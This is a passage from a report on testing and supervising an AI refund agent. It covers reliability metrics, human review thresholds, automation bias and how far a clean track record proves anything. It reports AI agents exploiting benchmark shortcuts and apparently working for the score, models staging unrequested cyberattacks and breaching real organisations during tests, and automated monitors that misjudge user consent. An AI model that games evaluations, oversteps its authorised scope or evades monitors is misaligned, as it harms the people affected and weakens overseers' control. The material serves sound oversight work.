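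The clerks' original decisions are still useful as the standard the agent has to meet, because they show how the staff perform on an ordinary day. Clerks who know they are being graded will probably be more careful. The graders should see the agent's and the clerks' decisions in random order and without names, though they may still be able to tell who made them. GDPval's graders may have recognised some models by their style, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The shop can make this less likely by reducing each decision to the same few fields (pay or decline, the amount, the reason) and grading the wording of replies separately. Graders will still disagree sometimes. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, although refund decisions should be easier to agree on than slide decks.

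Someone also has to check that the agent isn't passing by a shortcut. Lassiter and Bent report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom detect this. If a past case still has a note that reads "refunded 3 March", the agent can copy the outcome instead of judging the case, so the shop must remove such notes. It should also withhold some cases from whoever sets up the agent, because they may otherwise adjust its instructions until it passes those cases without doing any better on new ones.

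### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries will often fail at least once in eight. If the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding on all eight is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all k tries pass^k. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, which is almost 1 in this example. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the best result, but the shop needs a high pass^k because getting the other seven refunds right doesn't help a customer who received the wrong one.

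Two agents with the same average score can also fail in very different ways. Suppose one agent always gets the same 90% of cases right and always fails on the other 10%, perhaps those with partial refunds. Another has a 10% chance of failing on any case. If the shop runs each case eight times, the first agent gets 90% of the cases right all eight times, while the second does so on only about 43%. The first agent is far easier to use because the shop can send partial refunds to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. No rule can pick out which of the second agent's cases need checking.

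Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running every task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score measures predictability, not accuracy. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

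Consistency was low for all the models, so they often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Overall reliability also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well a model's confidence matches its results. It improved much less than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

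The researchers also made tools fail, altered the format of data, and reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Most models handled the technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording changed. The shop's customers will describe a broken lamp in different ways, so this weakness matters there too. The shop can easily test for it by rewording some of its test requests and checking that the decision stays the same.

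Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an organisation moves an agent from a pilot to production, and stricter ones for agents that work without review. They acknowledge using only two benchmarks and one software set-up for each, so the shop cannot take its pass marks from their results. An agent that does the wrong thing every time can also score well on reliability.

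Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 10 models over 23,392 runs, reports that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The models' ranking also changed. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks, 94.9%, but dropped to 66.7% on very long ones, where DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 all scored about 80% or above. Length mattered little when the job was extracting structured data from documents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) advises organisations to measure the reliability of each step on their own tasks, and to leave a margin because failures become more likely as a run goes on. For the refund agent, the steps might be finding the order, reading the photograph, applying the policy, calculating the amount and making the payment.

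METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. At 80% success, the horizon was only about three hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 16-hour figure is a rough lower bound.

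Few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of what they attempt, though a newspaper headline would probably use the 16-hour figure. Even an 80% success rate is far too low for the shop, which wants 99% of its refunds to be right. The shop also can't assume that a two-minute refund is safe because two minutes is much less than three hours. The horizon measures performance on METR's tasks, and a short job can still depend on an odd clause in the refund policy that the model misreads every time.

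### Measuring how much help the agent needs

In the tests described so far, the agent works alone. Feng and colleagues, whose five levels of autonomy appear in the first section, propose an "assisted evaluation" that also measures how much a person has to do. A user stands by while the agent works through a set of tasks. The organisation first chooses a threshold T, such as 98% of cases right, and then runs the test in rounds.

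In the first round the user gives no help. If the agent reaches T, it is at level 5, where the user is only an observer. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects certain actions in the next round, as at level 4. In the round after that, the user also answers questions and gives advice, as at level 3, and so on down to level 1. The user keeps a record of every intervention. The agent's level comes from the least involvement with which it reaches T. With invented results and a threshold of 98%, the refund agent's test might go like this:

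| Round | What the clerk does | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 93% |
| 2 | Approves or rejects payments above $50 | 96% |
| 3 | Also answers the agent's questions about the policy | 98.5% |

The agent passes in round 3, so it belongs at level 3. The shop has also learned why the agent needed help, which the managers could not have learned from an ordinary pass rate of 93%. Approvals fixed some of the errors, but more than a third of them went away only when a clerk explained the policy. If the clerk's record shows that the same three questions keep recurring, the shop could add the answers to the agent's instructions and start again at round 1.

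This testing can take a lot of staff time. An agent needs five rounds to get a level 1 rating, and in the last the clerk does most of the work. With 600 cases at two minutes each, that round would take 20 hours. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the agent seems to belong, then giving less help if it passes and more if it fails. They also allow another AI system to stand in for the user. This saves staff time, but it shows how the agent works with that system, not with a clerk.

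The shop would also need fresh cases or a different clerk for each round, because a clerk who has seen a case in round 1 knows the answer by round 3. The result also depends on the clerk, since a good one can rescue an agent that would fail with a beginner. An agent slightly below the threshold gets another chance to pass by luck in every round. A final run on new cases, at the level the agent has apparently reached, would guard against this.

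Feng and colleagues only sketch the procedure and report no trial of it, so nobody yet knows whether two organisations would give the same agent the same level. With a single threshold, a $20 error also counts the same as a $5,000 one. The shop could set T separately for each kind of action, which fits how it has already divided the agent's authority. It should treat the resulting level as a maximum. ExxonMobil, as described earlier, runs some systems with less autonomy than their capability allows because of what an error would cost.

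### Does the agent stay within its authority?

An agent can decide every refund correctly and still do something nobody authorised, such as editing a customer's address to clear a failed delivery from its queue. Graders who check only the refund decisions would miss this, so they also need to read what the agent did at each step.

Rabanser and colleagues did this for τ-bench, using a language model to check the full record of each conversation for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and cases in which a customer talked the agent out of following the policy. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The researchers left these results out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the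 time and does great harm in the other 1%. The judging model can also make mistakes, so a shop that copies the method should have a person read some of the records.

In the best test cases, the easiest way to finish the job is outside the operating envelope. One example is the $80 refund mentioned earlier, which the agent could split into two $40 payments if the test payment system accepts them. The agent should instead stop and pass the case to a clerk. The shop should count an attempt to split the payment as a failure even if another control blocks it, because someone may set up that control wrongly in live use, leaving only the agent's own behaviour to protect the money.

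Developers have begun to hold back models that do not reliably stay within their authorised scope. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model showed this failure in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The decision shows that a developer can judge a model unfit for release even after finding it capable enough to sell.

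The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested cyberattack on targets outside its assignment. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). OpenAI's cyberattack filters were off during the test, so the figures do not describe the product that customers use.

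These figures show the opposite trend from the τ-bench results, where newer models kept to the rules better. Both findings may well be right, because the tasks are so different. A model might get better at following a refund policy but become more likely to overstep when it has powerful tools and a hard technical goal. The shop therefore can't assume the next version of its model will respect the limits as well as the current one. It needs to repeat its own scope tests whenever the model or the agent's tools change.

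### When a system recognises the test

Relying on any of these tests means assuming that the agent will behave at work as it did in the test. That assumption may be wrong if the model can recognise a test. Invented customers tend to have tidy names, round amounts and problems that fit the policy. A model that notices these signs might follow the rules more carefully than it would with real customers, or it might try to do whatever it expects the graders to reward.

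In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber skills. METR investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. This doesn't show that an agent handling refunds would do the same, but a high test score is weaker evidence of how well a system will do a job if the system may have been working for the score.

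Using real requests, with their spelling mistakes and missing order numbers, makes a test harder for the agent to recognise. The shop can also run the agent in shadow mode, where it handles live requests without affecting customers, and compare its decisions with those in the test. If the agent escalates 10% of doubtful cases in the test and only 2% of similar ones in shadow mode, something is wrong with the test or with the agent. A small difference is reassuring but doesn't rule out that the agent behaves differently when tested, since it might recognise shadow mode too.

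### A test is also a deployment

In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed similar failures the same month. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in a test.

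Those tests measured hacking skills and involved far more dangerous tools than a refund agent would have. But an ordinary business test can also affect real people. If the shop runs its 600 cases with the live email account, customers may get a second reply to a complaint from last March. If it uses the live payment system, the hostile cases could cost it money. The test also gives the agent access to the names, addresses and purchases of hundreds of customers.

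The shop should therefore give the test its own operating envelope, written before the agent's first run. The agent can work on a copy of the order records, with a dummy payment system and an email tool that delivers nothing. Its credentials, and not just its instructions, should keep it out of the live systems, as with the limits on its ordinary work. Someone needs to watch the run and be able to stop it. Before the real cases go in, that person should check that the dummy systems are cut off from the live ones.

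## Which actions a person should check, and how well people check

Testing estimates how often the shop's agent gets a refund wrong, and grading shows what a wrong refund costs. To decide which refunds a clerk should check, the managers also need to know the cost of a check and the detection rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that the clerk catches.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a refund is wrong, L the loss if it goes out, d the detection rate and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the shop expects to lose p × L on each refund. A check prevents the share d of that loss, so it pays when

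p × L × d > c

Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a clerk catches 70% of the errors, and each check uses $2 of the clerk's time. If the shop loses the whole amount of a wrong refund, a check saves more than it costs when the refund is over $2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $143. On average, the $2 check saves 28 cents on a $20 refund and $7 on a $500 refund.

The answer depends heavily on the detection rate:

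| Detection rate | Refunds worth checking |
|---|---|
| 100% | Above $100 |
| 70% | Above $143 |
| 20% | Above $500 |
| 5% | Above $2,000 |

At 20%, a check on a $300 refund costs $2 and saves only $1.20, so by this rule a shop with careless reviewers should review less. That would save money, but the managers would usually do better to find out why the clerks miss so much.

Clerks also stop some correct refunds. If they stop 1% of them, and each mistake costs $20 in emails and goodwill, the cost of a check rises by about 20 cents and the threshold rises to about $157. Timing has a larger effect. If the clerk checks after payment and the shop recovers only half of the money it finds missing, the original threshold doubles to about $286.

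The rule works for losses that the shop can price and that recur often enough to average out. It fails for harms such as emailing a customer's address to an abusive former partner. Suppose the managers value that harm at $1 million. If the agent does this once in 1,000 emails, a check that catches 70% of such errors prevents an average of $700 of harm per email checked. If it does this once in a million emails, the check prevents an average of 70 cents. The shop's test of 600 cases is too small to distinguish these rates, so the managers can't use the formula to decide whether the check is worthwhile. They may also set the $1 million figure too low, because the harm falls on the customer rather than the shop.

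An action that could cause a loss big enough to close the business is a problem even when its average loss is small, because the shop could not make up the loss in later years. It is safer to remove the permission for such an action. If the work needs the permission, the shop can require approval regardless of the formula's result and add a second control for errors the approver misses.

### When to act, ask or pass a case on

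The rule is much older than AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that can classify an item or "reject" it, leaving it unclassified. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, he found that the best system rejects an item when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from rejecting it.

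For the refund agent, rejecting means passing the case to a clerk. If clerks never made mistakes, this would cost c, and the agent should pass on any case where p × L > c. But clerks miss a share 1 − d of the errors, so passing a case on costs c + (1 − d) × p × L. Substituting this cost into Chow's condition and subtracting (1 − d) × p × L from both sides gives p × L × d > c.

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research added the option of asking. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used a program called LookOut, which helped people to schedule meetings, as his main example. LookOut had to guess whether a user wanted its help. The formula, which UBC's lecture slides reproduce, weighs the value of acting when the user has the goal and when the user does not by the probability p of each:

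expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

A matching formula gives the expected utility of doing nothing, and the system picks the option with the higher expected utility. Knowt's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a set of study notes on the paper, explains that adding a question as a third option produces two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

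Suppose a customer complains about a scratched lamp, and the agent has to guess whether she wants a refund. An unwanted refund costs $20 to sort out, failing to offer a wanted one costs $5, and asking costs $1 in time. If p is the probability that she wants a refund, giving one has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p), and doing nothing has an expected cost of 5 × p. The agent should therefore do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 95%, and give the refund if it is above 95%. If it couldn't ask, it would have to give the refund whenever p was above 80%, and would get more cases wrong. This calculation is weak in assuming that every question costs the same, because the fiftieth question of the day probably costs more than the first or gets a worse answer.

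### Why escalation needs calibrated confidence

The 2% error rate is an average over easy and hard cases. If each of 100 refunds of $50 has a 2% chance of being wrong, checking one saves an average of 70 cents, less than the $2 the check costs. But if 90 of them have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and the other ten have a 15.5% chance, the average is still 2%, and checking one of the ten saves about $5.40. If the shop knew which ten they were, a clerk could check only those and see over three-quarters of the expected errors.

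An agent that escalates when it is unsure is supposed to pick out those ten. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the refunds on which it reports 95% confidence are right. If it reports 99.5% confidence on all 100, the clerk sees none of them.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. The shop could set a separate threshold for each kind of request. If the agent is overconfident about gifts but accurate about broken parcels, it should escalate gift requests even at some confidence levels where it would handle broken parcels itself. To set the thresholds, the managers would group past cases by kind and reported confidence, then count how many the agent got right in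 each group. They have to repeat the count when the model changes.

### Forms of supervision compared

| Form | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Harm that nobody can undo, if the approver notices it | Errors that look right in the summary; anything after the approver stops reading |
| Retrospective review of everything | Errors that later evidence exposes, such as a courier's report | Harm that is already final |
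| Review of a random sample | Steady or widespread errors; gives an error rate | Most single errors, and rare ones for a long time |
| Escalation by the agent | Cases that the agent finds doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| Automated monitor | Known kinds of dangerous action, at any volume | Unfamiliar dangers, and cases that turn on what someone really agreed to |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between people "in the loop", who approve each decision, people "on the loop", who step in on exceptions, and people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall results. People over the loop can supervise a large volume of decisions, but they discover harm to an individual late.

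Sampling takes little time for what it catches. If the agent misreads a clause and gets all 600 of a day's refunds wrong, a clerk who reads ten the next morning will almost certainly notice. If it gets one refund a day wrong, a clerk who reads 60 of the 600 will come across an error about once in ten days and, if they recognise 70% of the errors they read, will catch one about every two weeks. Sampling should also cover refunds below the $143 threshold, because customers who learn that nobody checks small claims may start making more of them, which would make the 2% figure out of date.

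Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on "auto mode", an automated monitor for its programming agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Before a riskier action, such as running a command, a second model reads the user's messages and the proposed action. The engineers removed the agent's own explanations from what this model reads, so that a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. The model makes a quick first pass to flag anything suspicious, then a slower one to reconsider what it flagged. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

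On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower pass cut this to 0.4%, or about 40 needless stops instead of 850, but it also led to more misses. The engineers had collected 52 real cases in which the agent did something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised. The quick pass missed 6.6% of them and the full monitor missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

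In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A monitor for the refund agent might similarly treat a clerk's approval of one $80 refund as covering the next. Strict permissions, like those the fictional bank used for payments, handle this problem better than a model's judgement.

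### How many errors people catch

The 70% detection rate was an assumption, and research gives reasons to doubt it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of errors that automation bias causes. People follow wrong advice, as when a clerk approves a refund that the agent should have declined. They also overlook problems the system didn't flag, such as a customer's third claim in a month.

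The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and when they thought well of AI. Many approval screens let a reviewer accept with one click but require a written reason to refuse. If the manager wants errors caught, refusing should be easier than accepting.

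Much of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey's explanation, that online workers have little incentive to check carefully, is plausible. These results are encouraging for a shop with experienced clerks, but thirteen studies is a small number, and experts can also get bored and check less carefully.

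The most direct measurement of how well people check an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

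The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so having them also check the commands it allowed would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

At a detection rate of 13.6%, the shop's threshold for a check would be about $735. The shop has good reasons not to copy that number. Anthropic was arguing for a new default in its own product, and the testers had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own code. A clerk who knows the refund policy should do better than a tester in an unfamiliar environment. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because a clerk who approves refunds all afternoon is in much the same position.

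Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

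### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic has published two figures for how often users approve Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier article by its engineers gives 93%, and an article from August 2026 gives 97%. Anthropic treats the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

An approval rate alone cannot establish how well a person checks. If 2% of the refund agent's payments are wrong, a perfect clerk approves 98% of them, and a clerk who approves everything without looking approves 100%. A rate of 97% could come from a careful clerk, a careless one, or one who refuses the wrong 3%. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was always to refuse them.

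If an organisation requires too many approvals, users may bypass them altogether. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

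### When a person makes the result worse

A clerk who can overrule an agent can also overrule it wrongly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

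People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both in experiments where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse where the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the shop should have its clerks check the kinds of refund they decide better than the agent, which the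 test on last year's cases can show. A clerk who is worse than the agent at reading courier records shouldn't overrule it on lost parcels.

*AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), repeats the exercise for generative AI. It used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results, and covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Newer models have therefore not removed the problem, at least in experiments. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task, which favours giving clerks their own cases over having them check the agent's work on every case. That finding is a correlation across very different studies, and the researchers checked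 only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers. Without that feedback, people have no way to learn when the AI is wrong. When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When participants got both, the combination tended to do better (0.3), though the uncertainty range includes zero and none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment. Most clerks never hear what happened to a refund they approved, so the shop could easily try this by giving them a weekly list of the ones that turned out to be wrong.

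### The limits of review capacity

Agents can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, which they did after ten months. By then the company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

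| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, so the extra pull requests got less of it.

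Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is the best argument that the company lost little by this. The researchers treat that result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because counting reversals misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The findings also come from a single company that was enthusiastic about AI tools and did not limit its spending on them.

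Some public code is also getting less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor. But among the heaviest users of automation, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people together with AI closed without any explicit review, and that those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

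A shop can plan for this by first setting the number of careful checks. Suppose a clerk can check 50 refunds a day and catch 70% of the errors, or rush through 150 and catch 20%. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the careful clerk finds 0.7 errors a day and the hurried one 0.6. The careful clerk can also choose the 50 refunds with the highest p × L, so the difference in money saved is larger. When volume grows, managers then have to decide openly whether to hire, raise the threshold or slow the agent down. If the number of checks isn't set, the detection rate falls as volume grows without anyone having decided to allow it.

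### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting for its bias. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool because a person will review its output, and when the tool harms someone, both the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

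In the refund example, the shop tells its customers that a person reviews every refusal above $50. If the clerk catches 5% of the errors, 95 of every 100 customers the agent wrongly refuses still get no refund, and each refusal now has a clerk's name on it. The promise may also have persuaded the managers to launch an agent they would otherwise have sent back for more work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that responsibility should trace back to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A clerk with 20 seconds for each case meets neither requirement. Green similarly told the *Financial Times*, in a remark quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, that the people overseeing algorithms are often on a tight schedule with many cases to get through.

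Green proposes to move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. These requirements go further than the EU AI Act, which sets no detection rate for overseers to reach.

His argument is strongest where nobody has measured how well the reviewers perform, which seems to be usual. It is weaker against human review in general. Experts checking familiar work do better than the online workers used in many experiments, and in the bird-identification task people improved on the machine by 17 points. A business also needs a public vote on its refund system less than a government needs one on its benefits system. But the demand for evidence applies equally to both, and a deployer can meet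 it.

### Measuring and raising the detection rate

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some in their work, as in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. The shop could add 50 wrong refunds to the clerks' queue over a month and set the payment system to block them whatever the clerks decide. If the clerks catch 35, the detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 56% to 81%. That puts the threshold for a check between $123 and $179, which is precise enough to act on. If they catch three, the approval step provides very little protection.

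The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. A clerk can spot a $9,000 refund for a $30 lamp without checking anything, so a better test is a refund that looks fine until the clerk opens the courier's record. Planted errors should also be rare, because people who expect an error in every tenth case will probably look harder than people who meet one in fifty. The shop should tell clerks that it plants errors and show them afterwards what they missed, which also gives them the feedback that most of the experiments lacked. If managers use the results to punish individuals, clerks will refuse anything unusual.

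Asking for approval less often, and giving people more to assess each time, should help. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval. Some of those rejections are a matter of taste rather than safety, but they show that people read plans. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out. So the clerk's screen should show the photograph, the order and the relevant policy clause side by side. A fluent paragraph on why the refund is justified might do more harm than good.

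Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. But the clerk then spends the full two minutes that the agent was meant to save, so the shop would do this only for large refunds and a small random share of the others.

None of this helps if the clerk can't refuse a refund. If the shop judges clerks by how quickly they empty the queue, every refusal counts against them, and they will learn to approve. Clerks need enough time for each case, a refusal that stops the payment, and a manager who doesn't ask them to explain every refusal. They should also be able to halt the agent when it keeps making the same mistake, because refusing refunds one at a time doesn't fix the cause.

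## How much a track record proves

Once the refund agent is at work, its results become evidence too. Suppose clerks have checked its first 250 refunds and found nothing wrong, and the managers would like to check fewer. The more easily a worse agent could have produced the same clean record, the less it should reassure them.

### The rule of three

If the agent gets a share p of refunds wrong, and each refund is independent of the others, its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through 250 refunds without an error. At 2% the chance is 0.6%. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound, which solves

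(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n cases have produced no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. An agent with 250 clean refunds could therefore still be getting about 1.2% of refunds wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations without a single death, but restricted it to n above 30. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026), whose company has built a competing system, criticise the common practice of trusting an agent with a type of action after ten clean approvals. They point out that the exact formula gives an upper limit of 25.9% for ten clean cases, which readers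 can check for themselves.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so an agent with a bound of 1.2% may be wrong only 0.2% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. If a check costs $2 and catches 70% of errors, as before, an error rate of 1.2% makes it worth checking refunds above $238, while a rate of 0.2% raises that threshold to $1,429. Adding up the bounds for ten kinds of action exaggerates the risk further, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also raises.

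The rule can be applied only if the number of cases tested is known. A vendor that advertises "0% errors" may have tested only 20 cases, which leaves an upper bound of 14% on the error rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that, without the number of cases or a rounding rule, a reported 0% doesn't even establish that there were no failures.

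### When some refunds are wrong

If the clerks do find errors, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number. The values below come from *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter by the Particle Data Group, and work well when errors are rare.

| Wrong refunds found | Divide this by n | Upper bound after 250 refunds | Refunds needed to show at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.2% | 300 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.9% | 474 |
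| 2 | 6.30 | 2.5% | 630 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3.1% | 775 |

This makes the shop's test before launch look weaker. The shop wanted an error rate of at most 1%, but the agent could pass with two wrong refunds out of about 240, which leaves an upper bound of 2.6%. Even with no wrong refunds, the upper bound would have been 1.25%.

All these figures hold only if the clerks notice every error. If they notice only a share d, the upper bound on the error rate after n refunds with no errors found is about 3/(n × d). For 250 such refunds, the bound is 1.7% if the clerks notice 70% of errors, and almost 9% if they notice 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among its testers.

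How much a track record proves also depends on what the shop records. *READY or Not* (2026) separates an agent's own performance from the reliability of the agent and its overseers together. If a clerk must approve each refund the agent proposes, and the shop counts only customers' complaints, the record shows how well the agent and clerk perform together. Before removing the clerk, the managers need to know what the agent proposed, including every refund the clerk stopped.

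### Looking until the numbers please

The managers will probably look at the results every day. Suppose they plan to reduce checking as soon as the upper bound falls to 1%. They look after 300 checked refunds, and if there has been an error they look again after 474, 630 and 775. An agent that really gets 1% wrong has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these looks, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four. If the managers kept looking for ever, it would be certain to pass eventually. *Statistics* describes a related mistake in physics, where a limit may hold less often than physicists claim if they choose which kind of limit to report after seeing the data.

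Restarting the count after each error is worse still. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong will take about 21,000 refunds, on average, to get 300 right in a row, which is five weeks at 600 a day.

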